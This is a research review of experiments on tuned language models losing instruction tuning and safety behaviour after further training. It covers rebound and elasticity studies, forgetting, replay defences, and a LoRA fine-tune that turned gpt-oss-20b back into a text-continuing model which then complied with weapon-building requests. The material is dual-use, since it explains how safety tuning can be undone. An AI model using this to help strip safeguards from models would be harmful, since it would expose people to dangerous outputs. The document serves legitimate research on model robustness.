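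To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on ordinary instructions (the Alpaca dataset), truthful answers or safe answers. They saved a copy of the model after each third of the data and collected each copy's responses to held-out prompts. They then trained later copies on the responses of earlier ones (backward) and earlier copies on the responses of later ones (forward). For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, training between the first two copies gave a loss of 0.1589 backward and 0.2018 forward. Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes tiny, in one case 0.1719 against 0.1721.

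This consistent result needs an explanation, but a pull back to pre-training is not the only possible one. Loss depends partly on how predictable the target text is, so the earlier copies may have written responses that were easier to learn. Every copy had also already trained on at least a third of the tuning data, so going backward meant returning to a less tuned model, and no run went all the way back to the base model.

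The rebound tests used Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B. In one, the researchers trained the models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models then continued reviews from the first few tokens, and a classifier counted the positive continuations. In the other, the researchers trained the models on safe and then unsafe responses to questions, and a separate model scored the safety of new responses. Models trained on more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster after a little training of the opposite kind, before the fall slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the early drop to rebound and the slowdown to resistance as the models neared their pre-trained state.

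They repeated the tests under several conditions:

- Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later. A 72-billion-parameter model also showed the effect.
- TinyLlama checkpoints saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training showed a stronger effect with more pre-training, as did checkpoints from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens.
- The effect persisted when the researchers used direct preference optimisation for the reversal, and when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second.

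These results don't show a return to base-model behaviour, though they are unlikely to be a quirk of one model or method. Negative reviews are the opposite of positive ones, so the score could be falling only because the model is learning the new data. The fall would slow down in either case, because the score has less room to fall as it nears the level of the new data. The film-review test also differs from poisoning an instruction-tuned model. Junk and malicious documents usually aren't the opposite of good answers, and the models in the test continue text throughout instead of answering. Neither test measures the distance from the base model.

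Larger models may also show a stronger effect simply because they learn *any* new data from fewer examples, and Ji and colleagues found that they responded more strongly to both positive and negative data. The pre-training experiments are better evidence for elasticity because they vary k directly. But a checkpoint with more pre-training is also more capable, and may learn from new examples faster for that reason. Some of the tests also broke the theorem's condition, since 2,000 negative examples after 1,000 positive ones make l equal to 2.

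### Forgetting without a pull

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) traces the idea to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and treats the loss of safe behaviour as a case of it. No pull toward pre-training is necessary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the ordinary training step

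new weights = old weights − η ∇L(new data)

where η is the learning rate and the gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a small step, the effect on the old data is approximately

change in old loss ≈ −η ∇L(old data) · ∇L(new data)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the model improves on both datasets. If they point in opposing directions, the model gets worse at the old task as it learns the new one. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested this by training models on factual questions they had got wrong, then checking the ones they had got right. Most of the forgetting was on questions whose gradients strongly opposed those of the new material.

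Training on raw text could look like a pull back to pre-training even if no such pull exists. Web pages and news articles train a model to continue text but not to answer requests, so its tuned behaviour can drift or disappear while its base-model abilities are maintained. This would fit the loss of instruction-following that Jindal and colleagues saw after training on news, although a pull from pre-training would also explain that loss.

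When the new data resemble neither pre-training nor good answers, a pull from pre-training should still move the model closer to its base, while forgetting alone should move it toward the new data. Scaria and colleagues trained models on reversed answers, and the models learned to write backwards, as forgetting predicts. However, this poisoning took place during tuning and was not an attack on a finished assistant.

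Forgetting also depends on the training method, in a way that k can't explain. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned models with the same pre-training on the same prompts, using either reinforcement learning or supervised examples. Both methods improved performance on the new task, but supervised training caused substantial forgetting, while reinforcement learning left scores on earlier benchmarks almost unchanged. The KL divergence from the original model predicted how much a model forgot. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) adds that this distance doesn't fully account for forgetting, and that supervised training also did more damage to the model's internal circuits. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) ruled out the KL penalty as a primary factor in reinforcement learning's protection against forgetting.

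*The Hitchhiker's Guide* goes too far when it describes the old knowledge as destroyed. Zheng and colleagues restored most of a chat model's safety behaviour with ten examples, so a model can retain at least some of what it appears to have forgotten. That is a reason to doubt complete overwriting, but it doesn't imply that anything is pulling the model toward its base.

### Distance from the base model

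Most of this work measures safety or sentiment. But Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured distance from the base model directly and applied elasticity to individual training examples. They reasoned that an example has a large gradient when the tuned model assigns a very low probability to its target answer, and that such examples might undo tuning.

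In one study, researchers further fine-tuned two tuned models on 3,000 examples from the harmless Dolly dataset. They chose examples with large gradients, ones with moderate gradients, or a random sample.

| Model | Examples chosen | KL divergence from base | KL divergence from tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
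| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on large-gradient examples left both models closer to their bases and further from their tuned versions. This is the most direct evidence here for movement toward pre-training, and it came from harmless data. But we can't calculate what fraction of the way back to their bases the models moved without knowing how far the original tuned models were from those bases. The Llama model remained much closer to its tuned version than to its base.

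The examples suggest that short answers are the cause. Those with large gradients had target answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for moderate gradients, and many were classification tasks or questions with short factual answers. Bach and colleagues describe them as a format mismatch, since the tuned models tended to give longer replies. Training on short answers would remove that tendency, which the base model may never have had. The model would then be closer to its base in that respect but still answer requests, like the model that Shi and colleagues trained on biomedical questions.

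Bach and colleagues also compared each example's gradient with the direction from the tuned model's weights to the base model's. In one part of Qwen's final layer, the cosine similarity was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones. They treat this as preliminary support for elasticity. But training moves weights against the gradient, so under the paper's definitions a positive similarity would mean that the training step moves the weights away from the base model's, unless the calculation used the opposite sign.

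### Rebound in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced rebound and proposed a different cause. Each supervised training step raises the probability of what is in the data and lowers the probability of what the model currently favours. They call the first effect the driving force and the second the rebound force. In the simplest version of their theory, where a response is a single token, the rebound force is

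−a Σ pᵢ² + (1 − a) Σ qⱼ²

where a is the model's chance of giving an aligned response, the pᵢ are the probabilities of particular responses among the aligned ones, and the qⱼ are the same for the rest. A negative value pushes the model away from alignment.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time and otherwise gives one of 100 harmful responses with equal probability. If it always refuses in the same words, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about −0.90. If it chooses equally among ten refusals, the force is only about −0.09. A model loses a narrow habit quickly because training pushes down hardest on its most likely responses. The formula doesn't include the pre-training data or how much of it there was.

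To test the theory, Huang and colleagues briefly instruction-tuned base models on Alpaca, trained them on safe responses and then switched to unsafe ones. Safety fell rapidly to its starting level, however long the safe training had lasted. Misaligned models trained on harmful advice were just as unstable and recovered after only a few steps on good advice. Models that had learned one fixed refusal lost it faster than models with varied refusals, even when the later training data were ordinary Alpaca examples. Alpaca wasn't entirely neutral, since the models had already trained on it at the start, but the result can be explained without a pull back to pre-training.

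The researchers also checked whether models whose behaviour had returned to its starting level still differed from the base model. They selected Gemma-2-2B models whose safety scores matched the baseline to within half a percentage point, and measured the probability these models gave to the earlier safe responses. In one run, the base model's average log-probability per token was −1.376. After 128 steps of safe training and the reversal, it was −1.152. With 1,024 steps of safe training, it was −1.041, or about 40% more probability per token than the base model gave. Some of this increase could come from the unsafe training, which used similar conversations, but that wouldn't explain why longer safe training left a larger trace.

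Huang and colleagues note that a pull toward pre-training could exist alongside these traces but can't explain them by itself. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a different theory that also doesn't rely on such a pull. It attributes the loss of safety to the curved path that weights follow during training, which can lead into regions that matter for safety even if the first steps avoid them.

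The traces also affected later training. When Huang and colleagues retrained the reverted models on safe responses, those that had earlier received more safe training recovered faster. Similarly, a model that had once learned to give harmful advice and had since returned to normal needed only a few steps of malicious training to become misaligned again.

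## Experiments with ordinary text

Training on harmless text also changes tuned models, so if a model follows instructions less well after training on malicious text, the malicious content may not be the cause. Any claim about the effect of poisoning therefore needs a comparison with the effect of harmless text. In two studies from 2024, tuned models moved part of the way back toward their base models after training on harmless text, much further on some tests than on others.

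### A billion tokens of news

Jindal and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens of news articles, which averaged 650 tokens each. On the strictest IFEval score, which counts a prompt only if the reply meets every constraint in it, the model's score fell from 35.3% to 29.2%, 26.8% and 22.6% respectively. The untouched base model scored 9.1%, so the reversion fractions are 0.23, 0.32 and 0.49. Almost half of the loss came with the first 100 million tokens. The other three IFEval scores give somewhat lower fractions for the full billion tokens, from 0.36 to 0.43.

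The table compares several tests after a billion tokens. The last column uses a base model trained on the same news in place of the original base model.

| Test | Tuned | Tuned, after news | Base | Base, after news | Reversion fraction | Fraction using retrained base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 35.3 | 22.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GSM8K, strict | 75.0 | 55.4 | 49.2 | 39.0 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
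| GSM8K, lenient | 75.1 | 68.0 | 49.6 | 47.1 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag | 75.8 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 51.7 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On IFEval, the tuned model went about halfway back to base-model behaviour, whichever base model we compare it with. The choice of base model matters more on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Part of the tuned model's drop in strict score there probably occurred because training on news lowers any model's score. Allowing for this, the model went 54% of the way back rather than 76%.

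The gap between the two GSM8K scores shows that the model lost the answer format well before it lost the ability to do the mathematics. Strict scoring accepts an answer only if it has the same form as in the worked examples in the prompt, while lenient scoring takes the last number in the reply. Before training on the news, the tuned model almost never gave a right answer in the wrong form, but it did so on about 4% of problems after 100 million tokens, 8% after 500 million and 13% after a billion. Its lenient score fell six points over the first 100 million tokens and only about one more after that.

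But that format doesn't come only from instruction tuning. After training on 100 million tokens of news, the base model also began to give right answers in the wrong form on 14% of problems. Both models had five worked examples to copy from, so part of what they lost was the tendency to follow a pattern in the prompt, which base models also have.

HellaSwag gives better evidence that the model moved toward its base rather than simply getting worse. It tests whether a model can pick the best ending for a short description of a scene. Instruction tuning had lowered the score, and training on news reversed more than half of that drop. The same training slightly lowered the base model's score, so the rise probably isn't a general effect of training on news.

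The tuned model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions, didn't change. But the base model gained 3.5 points from training on the news, and a similar gain may have hidden a loss in the tuned model. The tuned model's MMLU score rose from 63.8% to 65.5%. The base model scored 62.1%, too close to the tuned model's starting score for a useful estimate of movement as a fraction of the gap, but the rise is evidence against general damage.

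### A billion tokens in another language

In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then prompted it in Chinese and English. They measured repetition as the share of four-token sequences in the prompt and output that were duplicates.

| Measure | Tuned | After Chinese text | Base | Reversion fraction |
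|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Chinese prompts | 0.103 | 0.552 | 0.796 | 0.65 |
| Repetition, English prompts | 0.080 | 0.137 | 0.843 | 0.07 |
| Toxic outputs, Chinese prompts (%) | 0.22 | 5.74 | 24.80 | 0.22 |
| Toxic outputs, English prompts (%) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 20.30 | 0.00 |
| Outputs in Chinese, Chinese prompts (%) | 0.95 | 83.50 | 79.45 | 1.05 |

The model became much more repetitive and somewhat more toxic in Chinese, but hardly changed in English. The most likely reason is that training changes a model's predictions most in contexts that resemble the training text, and English prompts look nothing like Chinese documents.

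The tuning was probably also weaker in Chinese to begin with. Before the new training, the chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, so when it switched to Chinese, it had little practice at being an assistant in that language.

Li and Lee's other runs support this. To try to limit forgetting, Li and Lee froze some of the model's layers or trained only small add-on modules, and the resulting models varied widely in how often they answered in Chinese. If the English answers stayed as repetitive as the original chat model's, the figures imply that repetition within the Chinese answers was between 0.59 and 0.67 in all nine models that answered in Chinese more than a quarter of the time. Most of the variation in repetition therefore comes from how often a model wrote Chinese. The model trained with one add-on module, (IA)³, kept repetition at 0.109, but it still answered almost every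 Chinese prompt in English.

The last row of the table is the least informative, although it looks like complete reversion. The base model answers Chinese prompts in Chinese, but so would a model that had simply learned the new corpus. After training, the model wrote Chinese slightly more often than its base did, which suggests that it was at least partly following the new text. Li and Lee didn't train the base model on the same Chinese text, so we can't separate reversion from the effect of the new text.

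In one of their examples, the retrained model still answered a question as an assistant would, though poorly. When they asked about Mexico City in Chinese, inside the chat template, the original model replied in English with a numbered list. The retrained model replied in Chinese that the city was the capital and largest city of Mexico, then kept repeating that it had a long history and rich cultural resources.

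Truthfulness doesn't fit the language pattern. The reversion fraction on TruthfulQA was 0.79 in English and 0.32 in Chinese. These fractions are imprecise because the tuned and base models differed by about five points or less. Still, they are a reason not to treat English behaviour as completely safe. Knowledge again changed little, with MMLU rising from 46.6% to 49.1%.

### Smaller amounts, inside the chat template

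Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained four tuned models on 5,000 synthetic news passages about changes in the world, and separate copies on 3,226 biomedical documents. Even if each news passage had 1,000 tokens, the news set would be only a two-hundredth of the text that Jindal and colleagues used. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran all their tests with the chat template and also reported scores for the base models, so we can calculate reversion fractions for IFEval.

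| Model | Tuned | Base | After news passages | Fraction, news | Fraction, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7 | 57.2 | 65.8 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.7 | 45.3 | 64.4 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3 | 15.6 | 68.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Llama lost the most points on the news passages, 17, but that is the smallest fraction of the gap to its base model's score, because its base scores so low. The Qwen bases already meet many of the test's constraints, so the gap is smaller for the Qwen models.

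These results also help in interpreting the earlier news experiment. Jindal and colleagues and Padmanabhan and colleagues both tested Llama 3.1 8B with the same evaluation software. On one IFEval score, both got 15.59% for the base model, but Jindal and colleagues got 54.80% for the tuned model, while Padmanabhan and colleagues got 85.25%. The chat template is the most likely reason for the difference. If Jindal and colleagues tested without it, their results describe how the assistant behaves outside its normal setting. The newer results show that small amounts of raw text can weaken instruction-following even when the template is used.

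Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that this kind of training returns a tuned model toward its pre-trained behaviour. For each of seven tests, they compared how much tuning had raised the score with how much training on the news passages then lowered it. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. The abilities that tuning had improved most (instruction following, mathematics and coding) also declined most.

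That pattern is consistent with reversion but doesn't establish it. The gain from tuning and the later drop are both calculated from the tuned score, so a tuned score that was high by chance would inflate both. All three abilities also require long written answers, so anything that disrupts long answers would damage all three. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B fell to 24.5%, below its base model's 27.4%, which is a larger drop than reversion alone would cause.

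Tests on which the base model beats the tuned model are more revealing, because damage lowers the tuned model's score while reversion raises it. Qwen3-8B has two large gaps of this kind. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the base scored 56.5% and the tuned model 47.4%. After the news passages, the tuned model rose to 53.9%, a reversion fraction of 0.71. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the base scored 47.4% and the tuned model 34.7%, and the news passages lowered the tuned model's score to 26.9%, further from the base.

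### Why the same text can do more or less harm

The biomedical documents did much less damage than the news. Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute this to the models already knowing a good deal of biomedicine but little of the news. However, three of the four models also used a lower learning rate for the biomedical documents. Only Qwen2.5-3B used the same rate for both, and its fraction was still much higher for news (0.30) than for biomedicine (0.07). Unfamiliarity may well matter, but the evidence for it comes mostly from that one model.

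The learning rate affects how much instruction tuning the model loses. With ordinary training on the news passages, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 15% to 41% on questions about the new facts and had an IFEval reversion fraction of 0.63. At a learning rate chosen to limit side effects, it still reached 36%, but the reversion fraction was only 0.17. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) also found that larger learning rates caused substantial losses of earlier abilities when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on new tasks. Raising the learning rate to make poison more effective could therefore cause a loss of tuning unrelated to the poison's content.

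A model's spare capacity may also play a part. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and then on Spanish. Among models of the same size, those trained on more English forgot more of it, because a nearly full model has to overwrite something to learn. Larger models forgot less. The study concerns base models, but limited spare capacity could explain, as an alternative to elasticity, why heavily pre-trained models might be easier to disturb.

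The training objective matters even when the documents stay the same. Padmanabhan and colleagues developed a method in which a frozen copy of the tuned model is given the start of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model being trained has to match those predictions without the start, so it must store the missing information in its weights. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B answered 44% of the questions about the news and scored 77.7% on IFEval, compared with 41% and 65.8% after ordinary training. Much of the harm therefore comes from training the model to predict each document word for word, since contact with raw text doesn't undo tuning by itself.

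KL divergence from the original model was an unreliable predictor of forgetting. *RL's Razor* had found that it predicted forgetting, and Padmanabhan and colleagues saw the same pattern on the news passages in the two models they checked. On the biomedical documents, larger divergence went with less forgetting in three of four comparisons. Each comparison had only six runs, so this weakens the earlier finding but doesn't refute it.

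### Shorter answers are not base-model answers

Training on domain text seems to harm a model's knowledge less than the way it responds. Harmon and colleagues compared general Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained further on large amounts of code or mathematics. Across 12 benchmarks, they found low to moderate forgetting, which was lower in larger models and higher in the mathematics versions. Because the training started from base models, these results don't show how much instruction tuning would survive. But they suggest that a large fall in an assistant's scores after similar training doesn't necessarily mean it has lost its knowledge.

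The researchers also noticed that a model trained on code might answer a question about the US president and then go on to write code. This resembles text continuation, but the added code comes from the new training data.

Training on short questions and answers can have the opposite effect and make a model stop too soon, as in the biomedical fine-tuning described earlier. Shi and colleagues used 9,600 question-and-answer pairs for biomedicine and 9,600 for energy and engineering. Across their three models, scores on four benchmarks that require written answers fell by an average of 35 points.

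| Benchmark | Average change (points) | Typical answer before (words) | Typical answer after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MATH-500 | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| MMLU | −0.4 | none | none |

On MMLU, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Its knowledge could therefore look intact while its written answers collapsed.

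The fall in scores is larger than any drop in IFEval scores caused by training on a billion tokens of news, but the models did not revert to base-model behaviour. Base models tend to run on, whereas these models had learned to be brief from training data whose answers averaged about 30 tokens. The original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

Across 60 retrained models, the more a model's answers had shortened, the more accuracy it generally lost, with rank correlations from 0.77 to 0.84 on three of the benchmarks. Shorter answers reduce accuracy in mathematics when the model skips the working, and they also break the expected format. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of replies in which the scoring software could find no answer rose from 6% to 45%. On IFEval, models did only 11 points worse at meeting length limits, but at least 55 points worse on constraints that required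 a particular structure or content.

Shi and colleagues didn't report scores for the base models, so we can't calculate reversion fractions. But one result would be especially hard to explain as reversion. SmolLM3-3B solved 52% of 64 programming problems before the biomedical training and none afterwards. The four base models that Padmanabhan and colleagues tested solved between 37% and 56% on an easier version of the same test. A base model of this size can usually write some working code, so a score of zero suggests a new failure rather than a return to base-model behaviour.

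### Replay as a repair

A developer can often prevent these losses by mixing earlier behaviour into the new training, which researchers call replay. In Shi and colleagues' version, the tuned model first answers 9,600 general instructions, and the developer saves its replies. Each training step then uses equal numbers of new examples and saved replies, and minimises

total loss = loss on the new answers + 0.25 × KL(original model ‖ current model)

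where the software calculates the KL divergence at each token of the saved replies. The second term is zero as long as the model would still reply as it used to, so the model is free to learn new facts but pays a price for changing how it behaves as an assistant.

The choice of saved text affected scores across all five benchmarks, as it did for the earlier IFEval scores. The table shows the average decline, counting gains as zero.

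| Text replayed | Average decline (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1 |
| Answers from the new training data | 20.6 |
| The model's own text, generated without the template | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | 7.5 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | 2.4 |

The models learned about as many new facts in every case, so the protection barely interfered with learning. Good answers from another source protected the model much less than its own answers did. Training on the dataset's answers used a simpler loss, but the model's own answers still limited the decline to 3.1 points with that same loss. Shi and colleagues explain that answers in a different style pull the model away from its original behaviour in a new direction. In SmolLM3, replaying the dataset's answers even lowered MMLU scores by 12 to 18 points.

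Marek and colleagues found a similar problem with raw text. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and tried to preserve its general knowledge with replay text that the model generated itself. They prompted it with only the marker that opens a document, without a chat template, and it wrote a medical paper's title, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code, much like the documents in pre-training.

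Keeping the model's predictions on such text close to its original predictions almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge tests. This worked equally well with pre-training text from another developer's model, OLMo 3. But when the researchers trained the model to predict the OLMo text, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest that this happened because the model had to learn yet another new distribution. Adding clean pre-training text to dilute bad data may therefore increase forgetting.

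Replay can also help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites and found that mixing in ordinary instruction data improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%.

A simpler precaution is to keep the chat template during training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) first trained tuned models on plain sentences without the template, and their instruction-following deteriorated badly. It then presented each sentence as a user's message so that the models would continue to follow the template. Developers can also train the base model instead of the tuned one. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) trained a small add-on module on raw text using the base model, then attached it to the tuned model. Jindal and colleagues instead trained a base model on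 the news, then added the weight changes from instruction tuning.

Replaying assistant answers is the best-supported way to preserve behaviour, but Shi and colleagues tested it only on models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, over 300 training steps, with short, accurate answers as the new data. Training on a billion tokens of raw text would last much longer. The researchers also didn't test whether replay preserves safety behaviour, which malicious text would be more likely to weaken.

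## A deliberate reversal: gpt-oss-20b-base

In the experiments with news and Chinese text, tuned models drifted toward their base models as a side effect of learning something else. In August 2025 Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried to cause that drift on purpose. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss-20b, an assistant that reasons step by step before it answers, and Morris wanted to turn it back into a model that continues text. He trained it on ordinary web pages rather than poisoned data.

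The two gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2, according to *Introducing gpt-oss*. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes pre-training on trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, followed by reinforcement learning that taught the models to reason and use tools. The models' chat template, harmony, has separate channels for the reasoning and the final answer. OpenAI released the finished models but not the base models.

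### A small change to the weights

Morris first tried to get base-model text out of gpt-oss-20b with clever prompts, which didn't work. VentureBeat (2025) reports that he changed his approach after talking to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. The new idea was that most of what the model learned in pre-training was probably still in its weights, so further training would only have to change the model's default behaviour. A small, simple change to the weights might be enough for that.

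Morris made that change with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

new W = W + BA

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is the rank. A low rank restricts the update to a few directions and leaves far fewer numbers to train. A matrix with 2,880 rows and columns, the width of gpt-oss-20b, contains about 8.3 million numbers. A rank-16 update to it has 16 × (2,880 + 2,880) = 92,160, or 1.1% as many. After training, the developer can add BA to W and get an ordinary model of the original size, as Morris did.

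Such small updates can have large effects. In one test from the original paper, *LoRA* (2021), training 0.35 million parameters of GPT-2 Medium gave slightly better scores than training all 354 million. But GPT-2 was learning a new task in that test, so when a small update works, that doesn't prove the model is only recovering something it already had.

Morris's model card on Hugging Face, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, gives the training details. He used rank 16 on the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, in layers 7, 15 and 23 of 24. He trained 60,162,048 parameters, or 0.3% of the model. Training ran for 1,500 steps of 16 documents each, drawn from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. That makes 24,000 documents, but VentureBeat reports about 20,000. Morris skipped batches that might have overloaded the GPUs' memory, which may explain the difference.

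The count of 60,162,048 parameters doesn't fit the rest of the description. With the dimensions that OpenAI published, rank-16 updates to the MLPs in three layers would have 22 to 27 million parameters, depending on how the software groups the matrices. Rank 32 on those MLPs, plus rank 32 on the attention matrices in all 24 layers, gives exactly the right number. Morris may therefore have changed parts of all 24 layers, not only the three that the card describes, though the update would still be small.

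The training also used a modest amount of text. If every document had the maximum length of 8,192 tokens, the total would be just under 200 million tokens, and most web pages are far shorter. By comparison, Jindal and colleagues trained on a billion tokens of news, and their model's IFEval score moved about halfway to its base model's.

### Before and after

Morris announced that the model no longer reasoned step by step and again predicted the next token of generic text. His sample outputs fit that description. When he entered "What is the capital of France?", the model generated more questions, about who the president of Peru was, how many ounces there are in a pound and who wrote Harry Potter. It continued a greeting as a comment on an article about the cannabis industry in Florida, and it followed "google.com/" with a string of advertising codes of the kind found in web links.

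These samples look like base-model output, but the model card doesn't show what gpt-oss-20b wrote for the same prompts before the training. The training may not explain the samples, because Morris left out the chat template, and Kwon and Zou found that some tuned models write quizzes and web pages whenever the template is missing. Commenters at the time described gpt-oss as unusually inclined to treat any input as a chat. If they were right, the training did change the model's behaviour, but nobody has published a count of how often the model continues a text before and after it.

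The new model also complied with requests that the original would refuse, including requests for instructions on building a weapon. This is weak evidence of reversion, as it is with other fine-tuned models.

Some of the assistant remained, depending on how Morris presented the input.

| Input | Behaviour that Morris reported |
|---|---|
| Plain text after the marker that opens a document | Continues the text |
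| Plain text laid out as a dialogue between a human and an assistant | Sometimes replies like a polite chatbot |
| The original chat template | Still reasons and answers, with some loss of quality |

The dialogue result is hard to interpret, because a true base model trained on chatbot transcripts may also write a polite reply after such a prompt. The result with the original template is stronger evidence, because a base model that had never trained on the harmony markers would not be expected to put reasoning in one channel and an answer in another. Morris's model must have kept that behaviour from its tuning. How well it still works is unclear, since the card gives only his expectation that performance will be somewhat worse.

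One would expect this split from training on raw text without chat markers. Someone using the new model through an ordinary chat program might not notice the attempt to undo its tuning.

### Recovering a distribution

Some readers took the release to mean that Morris had extracted OpenAI's original base model. He replied that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", but not its weights. Very different weights can produce the same distribution.

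For example, suppose a model has only two weights and its output is *a* × *b*. In the base model, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, giving 6. Tuning raises *a* to 4, so the output becomes 12. Someone who can't change *a* could still bring the output back to 6 by training *b* down to 1.5, but then neither weight would have its original value. Similarly, Morris's update didn't change the MLPs in 21 of the 24 layers, so they still differ from the base model's unless OpenAI's tuning never changed them either.

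Recovering the original weights is a separate problem with a stricter test. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) measures success by the distance between the recovered weights and the originals. Its method needs several LoRA fine-tunes of the same source model, whereas Morris worked from a single model.

Morris's claim about the distribution is weaker, but it cannot be checked directly either. Calculating the KL divergence between his model and the base model requires the base model's probabilities, which only OpenAI has. A reversion fraction cannot be calculated either, because it requires the base model's score. The size of the "some error" is therefore unknown.

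The difference between gpt-oss-20b-base and OpenAI's original base model could also be large. Morris's training made the model write more like FineWeb, which is the right target only if the original also wrote that way. VentureBeat notes that critics suspected OpenAI of relying heavily on synthetic data (text written by other models). *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the models' lack of world knowledge. If the critics were right about the data, the original might produce far fewer blog comments and far more textbook-style problems than gpt-oss-20b-base does. In that case, gpt-oss-20b-base would resemble a typical base model more closely than the original did.

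Morris limited this risk by training briefly, with a low learning rate and a small update, because he wanted to teach the model nothing new. This makes it less likely that the model learned much from the web pages, but it could still have learned a style from 24,000 documents.

### A missing assumption

A Hacker News user called fallpeak suggested instead that instruction tuning both teaches a model how the assistant character behaves and trains it to treat every input as part of a conversation with that character. On this account, Morris's training removed only the second effect, so anything that resembles a chat still brings the assistant back. Another commenter objected that this was just a fine-tuned model with the wrong name.

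Fallpeak's explanation fits the behaviour in the table well, and it may also explain the missing refusals. If a request for something dangerous arrives as plain text, the model may simply continue it as if it were a web page, without taking on the assistant role in which it would have refused. Making the same requests inside the original template would test this. If the model still refused there, its refusals would have survived along with its reasoning. Morris didn't report such a test.

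Research on reasoning models makes it plausible that a small update could switch off a default behaviour. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They built hybrids that triggered reasoning behaviours in the base model at suitable moments. These recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had been trained on another model's worked examples. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mostly to teach a model when to use abilities it already has. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss to reason, so Morris may have needed to change only when the model uses those abilities.

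*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further (2026)* found something similar after a different kind of training. After further training on instructions, its 9-billion-parameter models all stopped opening their reasoning blocks when answering freely. For a model that had practised on repeated solutions, five updates on correct solutions to new problems closed nearly all of the resulting gap. The same updates barely changed a comparison model, so they had restored an ability rather than taught it.

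Still, the two explanations are partly compatible. A model that has stopped assuming it is in a chat has reverted to base-model behaviour on ordinary documents, even if it can still behave as an assistant in other contexts. But if fallpeak is right, Morris did not reverse the tuning as a whole.

### Memorised books

Morris also gave the model six excerpts from copyrighted books, and it reproduced passages from three of them. This may be better evidence than fluent web prose, since a model can't work out a novel's exact wording from unrelated web pages. But VentureBeat doesn't say how long the passages were or whether gpt-oss-20b could already recite them. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the usual minimum for showing that a model has memorised a text; shorter matches may be coincidence.

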